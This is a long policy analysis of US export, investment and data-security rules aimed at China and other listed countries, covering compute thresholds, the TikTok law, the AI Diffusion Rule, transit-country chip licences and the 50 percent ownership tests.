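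For AI, the investment rules depend partly on the amount of computation used to train a model. An American may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Below those limits but above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the US government. Unlike TPP, which measures a chip's speed, these thresholds count the total operations used in training. A thousand H200 chips running at their theoretical peak would take about two months to perform 10²⁵ operations, and real training runs would take longer because they fall short of that peak.

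The rule also bans investment in AI intended for military use or mass surveillance, whatever its size, and requires notification for AI intended to control robots. A threshold on training computation alone would miss small but dangerous systems.

The Treasury's first penalty under its outbound investment rules was a $200,000 fine for Amidi, the American parent of the organisation behind the start-up investor Plug and Play. In April 2025 a Chinese fund belonging to Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai firm that develops AI for robots. An American company must notify the Treasury when a foreign entity it controls makes a deal that the company would have had to report if it had made the deal itself. Amidi did not, as *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports. The penalty dates from July 2026, and the Treasury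 announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

The fine for the missing form was more than twice the investment. Nobody had to show that the money had helped the Chinese military or that the investment would have been refused.

The rule began as an executive order, which a later president could have withdrawn. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill. The act adds the other countries that usually appear on American adversary lists and extends the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write the new regulations, and in October 2026 the programme still covered only China, Hong Kong and Macau. Congress also authorised $150 million for the programme in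 each of fiscal years 2026 and 2027, ten times what the Justice Department said the data programme would need.

### TikTok

The video app TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and successive US administrations tried to force a sale. CFIUS examined ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, an app that ByteDance merged into TikTok, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. The government did not enforce the order. Federal courts blocked the administration's separate ban under IEEPA, partly because that law protects informational materials.

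Congress then removed the legal doubt by passing the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The act named ByteDance and TikTok and gave them until 19 January 2025 to complete a sale. After that date, app stores and hosting companies would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user for distributing or supporting the app. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the act on 17 January 2025.

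Few controls on a foreign company have been as specific as the 2024 US law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Apple and Google had removed TikTok from their stores, and restored it in February after the Attorney General assured them they would not be penalised. Trump postponed enforcement four more times that year. The sale closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

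Investors including the software company Oracle own most of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act would have counted the business as foreign-controlled. The act also bars the company from cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The company uses ByteDance's algorithm under licence and retrains it on American data, and it was up to the president to decide whether that satisfies the act.

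Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, so nobody else could make the government apply it. The app had some 170 million American users, and the president wanted a deal. The problem was therefore political, whereas the FCC's had been a vague definition of critical infrastructure. A ban on a popular AI model or chatbot from a listed country could run into the same political difficulty. Export controls would upset fewer American voters, but the companies losing sales would have reason to lobby for delay.

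### Who has to check, and what they must find out

All of these rules leave the first check to private companies, but they need different information.

| Rule | Who checks | What they need to know | A typical violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department data rule | The American company sharing the data | Who the other party is, and how many people's records it has received | Selling to a covered person, or to another foreign buyer without the resale clause |
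| PADFA | The data broker | Whether a listed country controls the buyer | Selling one sensitive record to such a buyer |
| CFIUS | The buyer and the American company, then the committee | Who is behind the buyer, and what technology is involved | Skipping a compulsory filing, or breaking agreed conditions |
| Outbound investment rule | The American investor | What the Chinese company is developing, and with how much computation | Not notifying, or making a banned investment |
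| TikTok law | App stores and hosting companies | Whether an approved sale has taken place | Carrying the app after the deadline |

A data seller knows what it is selling but may know almost nothing about the buyer, and a broker selling records at 12 cents each has little reason to spend money on learning more. An investor usually knows which company it is funding but has to find out what that company is building. The Treasury expects it to make a reasonable inquiry, and an investor that did not ask cannot rely on its ignorance. Investors can do this because they make few deals and can refuse to invest until they get an answer.

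An API provider is closer to the broker, with many small customers who can sign up in minutes. Its advantage over both is that it handles every request a customer makes, so it can check whether the pattern of use matches what the customer has told it. The broker cannot see how the data is used once it is sold.

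## Choosing which countries to list

Companies can only check their buyers once a government has named the countries. The five main American lists all include China but otherwise overlap little.

| List | Members | Is Venezuela on it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department data rule | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | Yes (July 2026) | The Attorney General, with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce |
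| Commerce Department technology rules (Part 791) | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, the Maduro regime | Only as the Maduro regime (2025) | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Outbound investment rule | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Not yet (October 2026) | The president at first, and Congress since December 2025 |
| "Covered nations" in 10 USC 4872 | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | No | Congress |
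| Country Group D:5 | More than 20 countries, among them China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus, Libya and Sudan | Yes (2025) | BIS, following the State Department's arms embargoes |

The lists differ mainly because they serve different purposes. Section 4872 of title 10 stops the Pentagon from buying certain magnets and metals from four countries. Congress later reused that list in PADFA and the TikTok law. Cuba isn't on it, so a data broker that sells health records to a Cuban company doesn't break PADFA, though it may well break the Justice Department's rule.

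Country Group D:5 has more than 20 members, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The list is this long because the United States imposes arms embargoes for many reasons, including civil wars. BIS uses this group for chips, so a company headquartered in Haiti or the Central African Republic faces the same restrictions as one headquartered in Shanghai. This does little harm in practice, since few companies in those countries want thousands of AI chips. The outbound investment rule covers only China, presumably because few Americans were funding AI companies in Cuba or North Korea.

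Venezuela's entries are the most doubtful. US forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, but the eCFR still listed the country in the data rule six months later. Part 791 lists Maduro's regime rather than the country, so it is unclear whether the entry covers the government that followed. The COINS Act, which will widen the outbound programme once the Treasury writes new regulations, also ties Venezuela's listing to Maduro's rule.

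### Getting on and off a list

Part 791 uses nearly the same test as the data rule, a record of conduct "significantly adverse" to US security. The Secretary of Commerce applies it using sources such as intelligence agencies' threat assessments. Neither test sets a measurable threshold, such as a number of incidents. After the Hikvision ruling, a listed country could expect little help from the courts.

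How a country gets off a list depends on who controls the list. The section of the data rule that names the six countries has no expiry date and no procedure for a government to request removal. To remove a country, the Attorney General would have to amend the section. Part 791 provides for the Secretary to review its list periodically. Only an act of Congress can change the list of four covered nations.

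BIS removes a country from D:5 after the State Department lifts its embargo, and the reasons can have little to do with technology. The State Department lifted its embargo on Cambodia in late 2025, about four years after imposing it and shortly after the United States and Cambodia signed a trade agreement. When a list governs AI chips, a diplomatic settlement over something else could therefore allow unlicensed sales.

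### A short list, an approved list or tiers

If the list names only a few adversaries, buyers everywhere else can order freely, the government handles few licence applications, and its allies have little to complain about. But a buyer in a listed country can work through a company in an unlisted one, so the rule depends heavily on finding out who is behind that company. For example, until November 2026, an American exporter could ship H200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre without a licence unless the exporter knew of a prohibited user or use.

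An approved list reverses the default by letting buyers in a few trusted countries order freely and requiring everyone else to get permission. The government would then review a sale to Malaysia, for example, before the chips leave. CFIUS has a small version of this in its four excepted foreign states. The drawback is a large number of applications from countries with which the United States has no quarrel, each of which has reason to ask why it was left out. Buyers may also look for another supplier. Approval doesn't prevent diversion either, since a smuggler can set up a company in an approved country.

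Whether to list barred countries or approved ones depends partly on what is being sold. One careless buyer of model weights in an unlisted country can defeat a short list of barred countries. An API provider can correct a mistake by closing the account, so an approved list would mainly leave ordinary developers in India or Mexico waiting for licences. Chips fall between the two because smugglers have to move each one physically.

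A tiered system sorts all countries into groups and gives each group different terms. It can also limit quantities, so that a middle group gets enough chips for ordinary business but not enough for a huge training cluster. The United States wrote such a system in January 2025 and never enforced it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying destinations that accepted security conditions. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, then used exceptions and quotas to divide the world into three groups.

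The top group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten European Union members. Companies located and headquartered there could buy almost without limit. The bottom group was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where BIS would generally refuse licences.

Every other country was in the middle, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Most buyers in each of these countries had to share a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H200s. There were several ways around the quota:

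- Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for one buyer, about 1,700 H200s, needed no licence and did not count towards it.
- A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with Washington.
- A data centre company that met strict security standards could apply for a much larger allowance of its own.
- Approved companies from the top group could build in middle countries, but could keep no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one of them.

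The quotas let countries in the middle group negotiate for more chips, which they could get by tightening their own security. A short list of adversaries gives those countries no reason to tighten it.

The way the rule sorted countries caused much of the opposition to it. Seventeen EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle group and the other ten were in the top group, although all 27 share a single market. Two European commissioners objected on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the rule as overreach. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones.

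Smith's argument depends on whether China had chips to sell. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. That weakens the argument for 2025, though a country planning data centres for the next decade could reasonably worry about a quota even before Chinese chips were available. Anthropic, one of the few large AI companies to back the rule, wanted a lower limit on orders that didn't need a licence, because smugglers could place many small orders.

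According to GAO, Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with some parts. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that BIS would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS objected to the rule's burden on American companies and its harm to relations with the dozens of countries it put in a second tier. *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips* reports that on the same day BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export controls. The administration was dropping the quotas but still trying to keep other countries from buying Chinese chips.

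The promised replacement did not come for 18 months. The old rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as Miller Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) notes, and companies had to judge for themselves how much of it to follow. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release itself counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review new regulations.

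BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Nobody enforced the quotas, so their effect on smuggling is unknown. The episode shows that partners may resist a public ranking before it has reduced their supply of chips.

Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. D:1 and D:4, which BIS uses for national security and missile technology concerns, include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the removal did not bring back a short list. The United States still has several levels of access, but no quotas or published top group.

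### Licences for five transit countries

The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a level by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

These five countries are listed because of the risk that chips will be diverted from them, which is a different test from the one for adversaries. BIS calls this risk "higher-than-normal" and, elsewhere in the same document, "unacceptable", but it does not accuse the five governments of hostile conduct. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This is easier than under the data rule, which requires two other secretaries to agree.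 According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need the new licence, but their transactions must be reported to BIS, monthly according to Stan. The exclusion covers much of the investment these countries most want to keep. Google, for example, has a US$15 billion project in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). A Malaysian company building in Malaysia needs a licence, as does a German company building in Singapore, although the German company could import the same chips into Germany without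 one.

A security argument for the exclusion is that American prosecutors can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries responded by discussing with US officials how to give Singapore companies "trusted access".

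#### Why list a country that is not an adversary

A licence requirement lets BIS check a sale while the chips are still in American hands. The exporter has to name the buyer, and BIS can ask questions or refuse. Without the requirement, investigators start after the chips have moved. The rule came days after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Concern about the region predates that case. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion" in an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary.

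Pressure can also make transit governments act. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would look more closely at data centres. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister told the country's data centre operators to comply with those rules within days. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with harsher penalties, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

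#### The objections

Transit countries bear the economic cost of a risk that may come from a few companies. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, but that projects relying on demand from Chinese firms may be in danger. On 13 November, bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. The rule came out three days later, so the smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls had already deterred lenders. It is too early to measure the cost of the licence requirement separately. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American lawmakers want more export controls in the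 annual defence bill, which gives lenders another reason to wait.

The Malaysian government also says it lacks the information to help. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Officials were struggling to enforce the rules without records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request supports both sides. A country that doesn't know who is importing the chips is a plausible place to divert them from. But the licence applications and monthly reports will go to BIS, and will help Malaysian customs only if BIS shares them. A year earlier, Cotton had proposed sharing information and having the US help Malaysia screen the real owners of its new data centre companies.

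Cooperation has political limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on others. He was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia, while the new licences apply to chips shipped to the country or transferred within it. Still, he ruled out any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The United States can require a licence without his consent, but it needs Malaysian police and customs officers to find chips that have already arrived.

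The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for grouping Brazil with four South-East Asian hubs without explaining why. It suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data centre. If so, the concern may be less about smuggled chips than about a Chinese company using them on site, which the rule's separate control on remote access already addresses. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that the measure is a licence requirement, not an embargo, but that it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer.

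An unexplained listing also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a government can't fix a problem it hasn't been told about. Malaysia had announced its own permits for trade in high-end American chips in July 2025, and in his letter Cotton credited Malaysian officials with cracking down, but BIS still listed the country. If BIS published what it expects of a transit country, such as a register of chip importers and checks on who owns them, Malaysia would know what to do and other countries could start before BIS listed them.

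## Deciding which companies and people belong to a listed country

Even with a complete register of chip importers, Malaysia's government might still not know which of them count as Chinese. A company can be incorporated in the Cayman Islands, run from Shenzhen and owned mostly by American funds. Whoever writes the list must decide which of these facts ties a buyer to a country, and exporters and AI providers must be able to check it.

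### Incorporation, headquarters, ownership and control

Place of incorporation is the easiest fact to check, because a public certificate records it, and the easiest for a company to choose. The parent companies of Tencent and Alibaba are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a rule based only on incorporation would miss two of China's largest technology groups. Incorporation is also narrower than registration. One commenter on the data rule complained that it would cover all 40 million firms registered in one of the listed countries. The Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) responds that a foreign firm may register in a country merely to protect its intellectual property there. The rule instead covers companies organised under a listed country's law or with their principal place of business in it.

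The location of a company's headquarters is better evidence of who directs it, since the company needs managers and offices there. The US chip controls depend on where the buyer and its "ultimate parent company" have their head offices, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, so an exporter must trace the buyer's chain of owners to the company at the top. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies the same test to a data centre's customers, as Morrison Foerster notes.

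An ownership test is based on shareholdings, while a control test is based on who can direct the company, whether through shares, board seats, contracts or debt. Shareholdings are easier to measure, but control is closer to what the government is worried about.

A rule can link a person to a listed country by citizenship, residence or employer. American rules differ in which of these they use, and the choice matters most for people who have left a listed country.

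### Covered persons in the data rule

The Justice Department's data rule combines most of these tests. Section 202.211 defines five categories of covered person:

1. A foreign company "organized or chartered under the laws of" a listed country, with "its principal place of business" there, or "50% or more owned, directly or indirectly," by listed countries.
2. A foreign company that other covered persons own by 50% or more.
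3. A foreign individual who is "an employee or contractor" of a listed country's government or of a covered company.
4. A foreign individual who is "primarily a resident" in a listed country.
5. "Any person, wherever located," whom the Attorney General designates.

The first four categories apply automatically, and only to foreign persons. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio is a US person under the rule, and so is an American subsidiary of a Chinese company. The Chinese company's American branch is foreign, because a branch has no legal existence apart from its parent. In one of the rule's examples, a Venezuelan resident owns half of a technology company. The company is not a covered person if it is organised only under American law, but it is one if it is also organised under the law of Luxembourg, and an American firm then may not license bulk personal data to it.

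The employment category can cover people with only a distant link to a listed country. A commenter described a Canadian contractor hired by an Australian company. A company incorporated in China owns half of the Australian company, and a Japanese citizen owns the Chinese company. The contractor is a covered person. The commenter thought the risk was far-fetched, but the Justice Department disagreed because the Chinese company formally controls the Australian one and the Chinese government has legal power over the Chinese company. An API provider using the same definition would have to refuse the contractor's account in Toronto, even though nothing about the account itself would show the link to China.

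Designation covers people whom the automatic categories miss. The Attorney General may designate someone whom a listed country owns, controls or can direct, someone who acts for it, or someone who knowingly causes a violation. Past or likely future ties are enough. The Attorney General must consult the State Department, according to the Justice Department's *Designation of covered persons*. Designated people remain covered inside the United States, according to official guidance reproduced in the University of Washington's *Covered Persons*.

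### The 50 percent rule

The ownership threshold comes from financial sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies whose American property it has frozen, known as blocked persons. In February 2008 it announced that the freeze also covers any company at least 50% owned by a blocked person. At first OFAC did not add separate owners' stakes together. A company in which two blocked persons each held 30% was free to trade, according to the informal advice described in White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. In August 2014, OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* began counting blocked persons' stakes "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly", so the same company became blocked.

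The ownership calculation starts with the listed parties at the top and works down one level at a time. A company counts as listed if listed parties together hold 50% or more of its shares, and its own holdings then count in full on the level below. If listed parties hold less than 50%, the company does not count as listed and none of its holdings count, as Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains.

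Suppose a listed party owns 50% of company A and 10% of company B, and A owns 40% of B. A counts as listed because its total is 50%. B's total is then

10% (held directly) + 40% (held by A) = 50%,

so B counts as listed too. The listed party's economic share of B is smaller, because it owns only half of A:

10% + (50% × 40%) = 30%.

Now suppose the listed party sells 1% of A's shares and keeps 49%. A no longer counts, so its 40% of B drops out of the sum and B's total falls from 50% to 10%. The listed party's economic share of B has hardly changed, at 29.6%.

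The same method can cover companies in which a listed party has only a small economic interest. If a listed party owns half of one company, which owns half of a second, which owns half of a third, the third counts as listed even though only an eighth of its profits belong to the listed party. A commenter made a similar objection to the data rule, about a company in which a listed country had an indirect interest of 25%. The department replied that the company is covered because another covered person owns half of it. This reasoning assumes that the listed owner can control each company in the chain, but an owner with exactly half of the votes can only block decisions, not impose them, if a single partner holds the other half.

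### One group of companies under five tests

Small changes in the threshold can change whether a buyer is covered. In the invented group below, Parent is headquartered in Shanghai and is on BIS's Entity List. The ownership tests all count Parent's shares by the method just described and differ only in their thresholds. For the headquarters test, a company's parent is whoever owns more than half of it, and a company with no such owner is its own ultimate parent.

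| Company and where it is run from | Who owns it | 50% or more | More than 50% | 25% or more | 20% or more | Ultimate parent's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Ireland | Parent 50%, an Irish firm 50% | Covered | No | Covered | Covered | No |
| B, Portugal | Parent 10%, A 40%, small investors 50% | Covered | No | Covered | Covered | No |
| C, Japan | Parent 60%, a Japanese firm 40% | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
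| D, Canada | Parent 10%, C 15%, small investors 75% | No | No | Covered | Covered | No |
| E, Germany | Parent 22%, a German firm 78% | No | No | No | Covered | No |
| F, Shanghai | Parent 10%, small European investors 90% | No | No | No | No | Covered |

The five tests cover three, one, four, five and two of the six companies, respectively. Only C, which Parent clearly controls, has the same result under all five.

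Changing "50% or more" to "more than 50%" excludes A, an equal joint venture, and B with it. Many joint ventures split their shares equally, so the wording determines whether they are covered. Anthropic's customer terms use "more than 50%", whereas the Treasury, BIS and the Justice Department use "50% or more".

Lower thresholds cover companies that a listed investor influences without owning, but they also cover E, where a German firm holds 78% and makes the decisions. The TikTok law uses 20%, and the FCC's rule on test laboratories uses 10%. These low thresholds do less harm than they would in a general export control, because the TikTok law applies to only a few apps and a manufacturer can send its device to a different laboratory.

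The ownership tests do not cover F because Parent holds only a tenth of it, even though F's managers and offices are in Shanghai, where the Chinese government can give them orders. If Parent moved its headquarters to Singapore, the headquarters test would stop covering C, but the ownership tests would still cover C as long as BIS kept Parent on its list.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied only to the listed legal entity, so they covered a branch in the same country under another name but not a separately incorporated subsidiary, even one the listed company wholly owned. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) changed this, partly because the agency had to keep publishing rules to name new affiliates.

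The new rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It applied the 50 percent test to companies on the Entity List, to BIS's separate list of military end users and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions. The rule added together stakes held by owners on different lists. If the owners faced different restrictions, the subsidiary got the strictest. In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third. One owner needs a licence for every American item and faces a presumption of denial, while the other has milder terms. The harsher terms apply to the third company whichever owner holds the larger stake.

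The rule restricted only foreign companies with listed owners, so a listed company's unlisted parent could still buy, as could an American company with listed owners. BIS's committee could exempt a subsidiary that posed no significant risk of passing goods to its owner.

#### Unknown owners and Red Flag 29

When an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, the Affiliates Rule requires it to keep investigating or apply for a licence, unless an exception applies. BIS added this duty to its published warning signs as Red Flag 29. The application has to name the listed owners and explain what the exporter did to find their percentages. If BIS then finds through its own research that the total is below 50%, it returns the application and tells the exporter that no licence is necessary.

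Under Red Flag 29, once an exporter has found at least one listed owner, the customer loses the sale unless it discloses its ownership. An exporter that finds none is still liable if a listed party turns out to own at least half of the customer, because the export rule applies strict liability. The exporter's ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. American companies are better protected under the data rule, which makes them liable only if they knew or should have known about the ownership.

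#### How many companies it reached

WireScreen (2025), a firm that sells data on Chinese corporate ownership, put the number of affected Chinese entities above 20,000, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. The larger figure includes companies that have closed. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the listed companies had an active majority-owned subsidiary, so a minority of large groups accounts for most of the added entities. Huawei had 131 majority-owned subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China, which used WireScreen's data.

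A second data vendor, Kharon, estimated in June 2025 that such a rule would newly cover thousands of subsidiaries. Most belonged to Russian and Chinese groups, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union, Britain, Singapore and Japan, where exporters were used to doing fewer checks. Both vendors sell the screening that the rule would make necessary, so they benefit from high estimates. A figure in the thousands is still plausible, since both reached it using separate data.

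By comparison, BIS's estimates for the different parts of the rule add up to only about 260 extra licence applications a year. Presumably this is because most of the affiliates buy nothing that needs American permission, and many exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply for a licence.

Kharon gives the example of Shanghai Suochen, a maker of engineering software. BIS listed the company and one direct subsidiary in September 2025 because they supplied China's military industry. The old rule did not cover several subsidiaries one level further down, which had worked with military customers for years, because BIS had not named them.

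#### Suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. As Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the suspension covered the whole rule, so subsidiaries of listed Russian companies also benefited.

BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) four days before the suspension was due to end, moving the end date to 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing talks on a broader agreement with China.

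As of early December 2026, an exporter may sell to a listed company's separate subsidiary, but not if the subsidiary is buying on the listed company's behalf. BIS says using a subsidiary as an agent, front or shell for the listed company would probably break the law. To prove a violation, the government has to show where the goods were meant to go.

The suspension matters less for the most powerful chips because the headquarters test, a separate requirement, covers a Shanghai company's Irish subsidiary whether or not BIS has named the parent. The suspension leaves a wider gap for chips below the control threshold and for other equipment, where the Entity List is often the only restriction on American sales to a named Chinese company.

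### Where ownership tests fail

#### Stakes just under the line

ByteDance's 19.9% of TikTok's new American business is the best-known stake set just below a legal threshold. A commenter on the data rule objected that a company 49% owned by a listed country presents the same risk as one that is 50% owned. The Justice Department conceded that the rule doesn't automatically cover the 49% company, but argued that a large minority stake doesn't necessarily carry the same risk as a majority.

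A 50% ownership threshold identifies control correctly on average, but it is wrong in some common cases. An owner with 49% wins almost every vote if the other shares belong to thousands of small investors who rarely vote, yet the 50 percent rule does not cover that company. The rule does cover a company whose 50% owner can be outmanoeuvred by an equal partner. Ownership also changes, and a single share sale can raise a stake from 49% to 51% without the exporter hearing of it.

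#### Control without shares

Under the Treasury's 50% rule, a company that a blocked person controls with a 45% stake is not automatically blocked, an example from Cleary Gottlieb's guidance. OFAC has applied the rule strictly to nominal ownership, according to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*.

A company from a listed country may be able to control a data centre operator without owning any shares in it. It could lend the operator the money for its chips, take the right to appoint the manager, and sign a contract for all of the computing power. Chinese internet companies have long used similar arrangements. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industry, many of them raise money through an offshore company that controls the Chinese business by contract and owns little or none of it. A Chinese company could use the same technique to run a business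 in Malaysia without appearing among its shareholders.

#### Nominees and funds

A nominee shareholder holds shares in its own name for someone else. If a listed company owns a business entirely through nominees, the public register shows no listed owner, so the exporter has no reason to apply Red Flag 29. The arrangement may be recorded only in a private agreement that neither the exporter nor the government has seen.

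In a typical investment fund, investors supply nearly all of the money, while a manager with a small stake makes the decisions. Suppose Chinese investors put up 45% of a Luxembourg fund, and a manager in Beijing, who makes all its decisions, holds another 1%. A rule that covers funds with at least 50% Chinese ownership would miss this fund and the companies it buys. The same rule would cover a fund run by a Boston firm if passive Chinese investors supplied 60% of the money, even though nobody in China had any say in it. A rule based on voting power would cover the first fund but not the second, so the drafter has to specify whether the threshold applies to money or votes.

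#### Missing registers

Even accurate ownership figures don't help exporters who can't get them. A commenter told the Justice Department that China's internet regulator had ordered databases of companies and their owners to block users outside China, and that small American firms would struggle to identify covered persons. Another said it is often nearly impossible to find out who owns a company in a listed country.

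The department replied that American companies already have to check ownership under the Treasury's sanctions, and that the rule requires them to check only their own customers, suppliers, staff and investors.

The duty is therefore not new, but companies may not perform it well, and Chinese records may be less open than they were when the Treasury wrote its rule. BIS warns of "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". An API provider also has many more customers to check than a chip exporter does.

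### Founders and headquarters that move

A company that leaves a listed country can be hard to classify even if it hides nothing. Suppose three Chinese engineers start an AI company in Beijing, then move to Singapore, incorporate a new company there, shift the head office and keep 60% of the shares. Under the data rule, the new company is not automatically a covered person, because it is organized under Singapore law, has its principal place of business there, and its main owners live there. It also passes the chip controls' headquarters test, though since November 2026 it would need a licence for advanced chips because it is in Singapore.

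Other American rules would treat the founders differently. According to the Treasury Department's *Person of a country of concern*, the outbound investment rule counts any citizen or permanent resident of a listed country who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States. The founders would still count in Singapore, so an ownership test based on that definition would attribute their 60% stake to China.

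The sanctions on Cuba use the broadest definition. OFAC's *National* defines the term to include anyone who has lived permanently in Cuba at any time since the sanctions took effect, with narrow exceptions. It also covers any organisation incorporated or based there at any time since then, even if it has moved away.

If an AI company that moves from China to Singapore counts as Singaporean from the day it arrives, its owners can change its status just by renting an office. But if it counts as Chinese forever, its founders have no reason to cut their ties with China, and the United States loses companies that wanted to leave.

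The Justice Department worries about governments that can compel companies to hand over data, whatever the companies want. For that reason it refused a commenter's request to exempt covered persons who are ethical and follow the rules. By the same reasoning, a company's move out of a listed country should count only if it ends that government's power to compel the company. The move doesn't end that power if most of the engineers and servers are still in Beijing, even if the chief executive and official address are in Singapore. A drafter could therefore look at where the staff work and where the company keeps its models, or could treat a company as belonging to the listed country for a fixed period, perhaps two or three years, after it leaves. Either test would require more information than a headquarters address.

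Under the data rule, a company that has moved is covered only if the Attorney General designates it. The Attorney General can designate a company that used to be under a listed country's control, so officials could designate the Singapore company if they had evidence against it. Until they do, American firms can deal with it freely.

### Bright lines and control tests

The Justice Department defended its 50% ownership threshold on the ground that companies need an objective test and already know this one from sanctions work. Because a bright-line test like this requires only arithmetic, a bank or chip distributor can automate it, and two honest exporters with the same records will reach the same answer. But evaders also know the threshold and can sell just enough shares to fall below it.

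A control test is harder to evade than an ownership threshold because it can cover a 49% owner, a lender who appoints the manager, or a fund manager with a 1% stake. But exporters would have to judge who controls each customer, and they rarely see shareholder agreements or loan contracts. Cautious exporters would refuse anyone with a Chinese investor, while others would find reasons to go ahead, so a customer would learn its status only by trying to buy.

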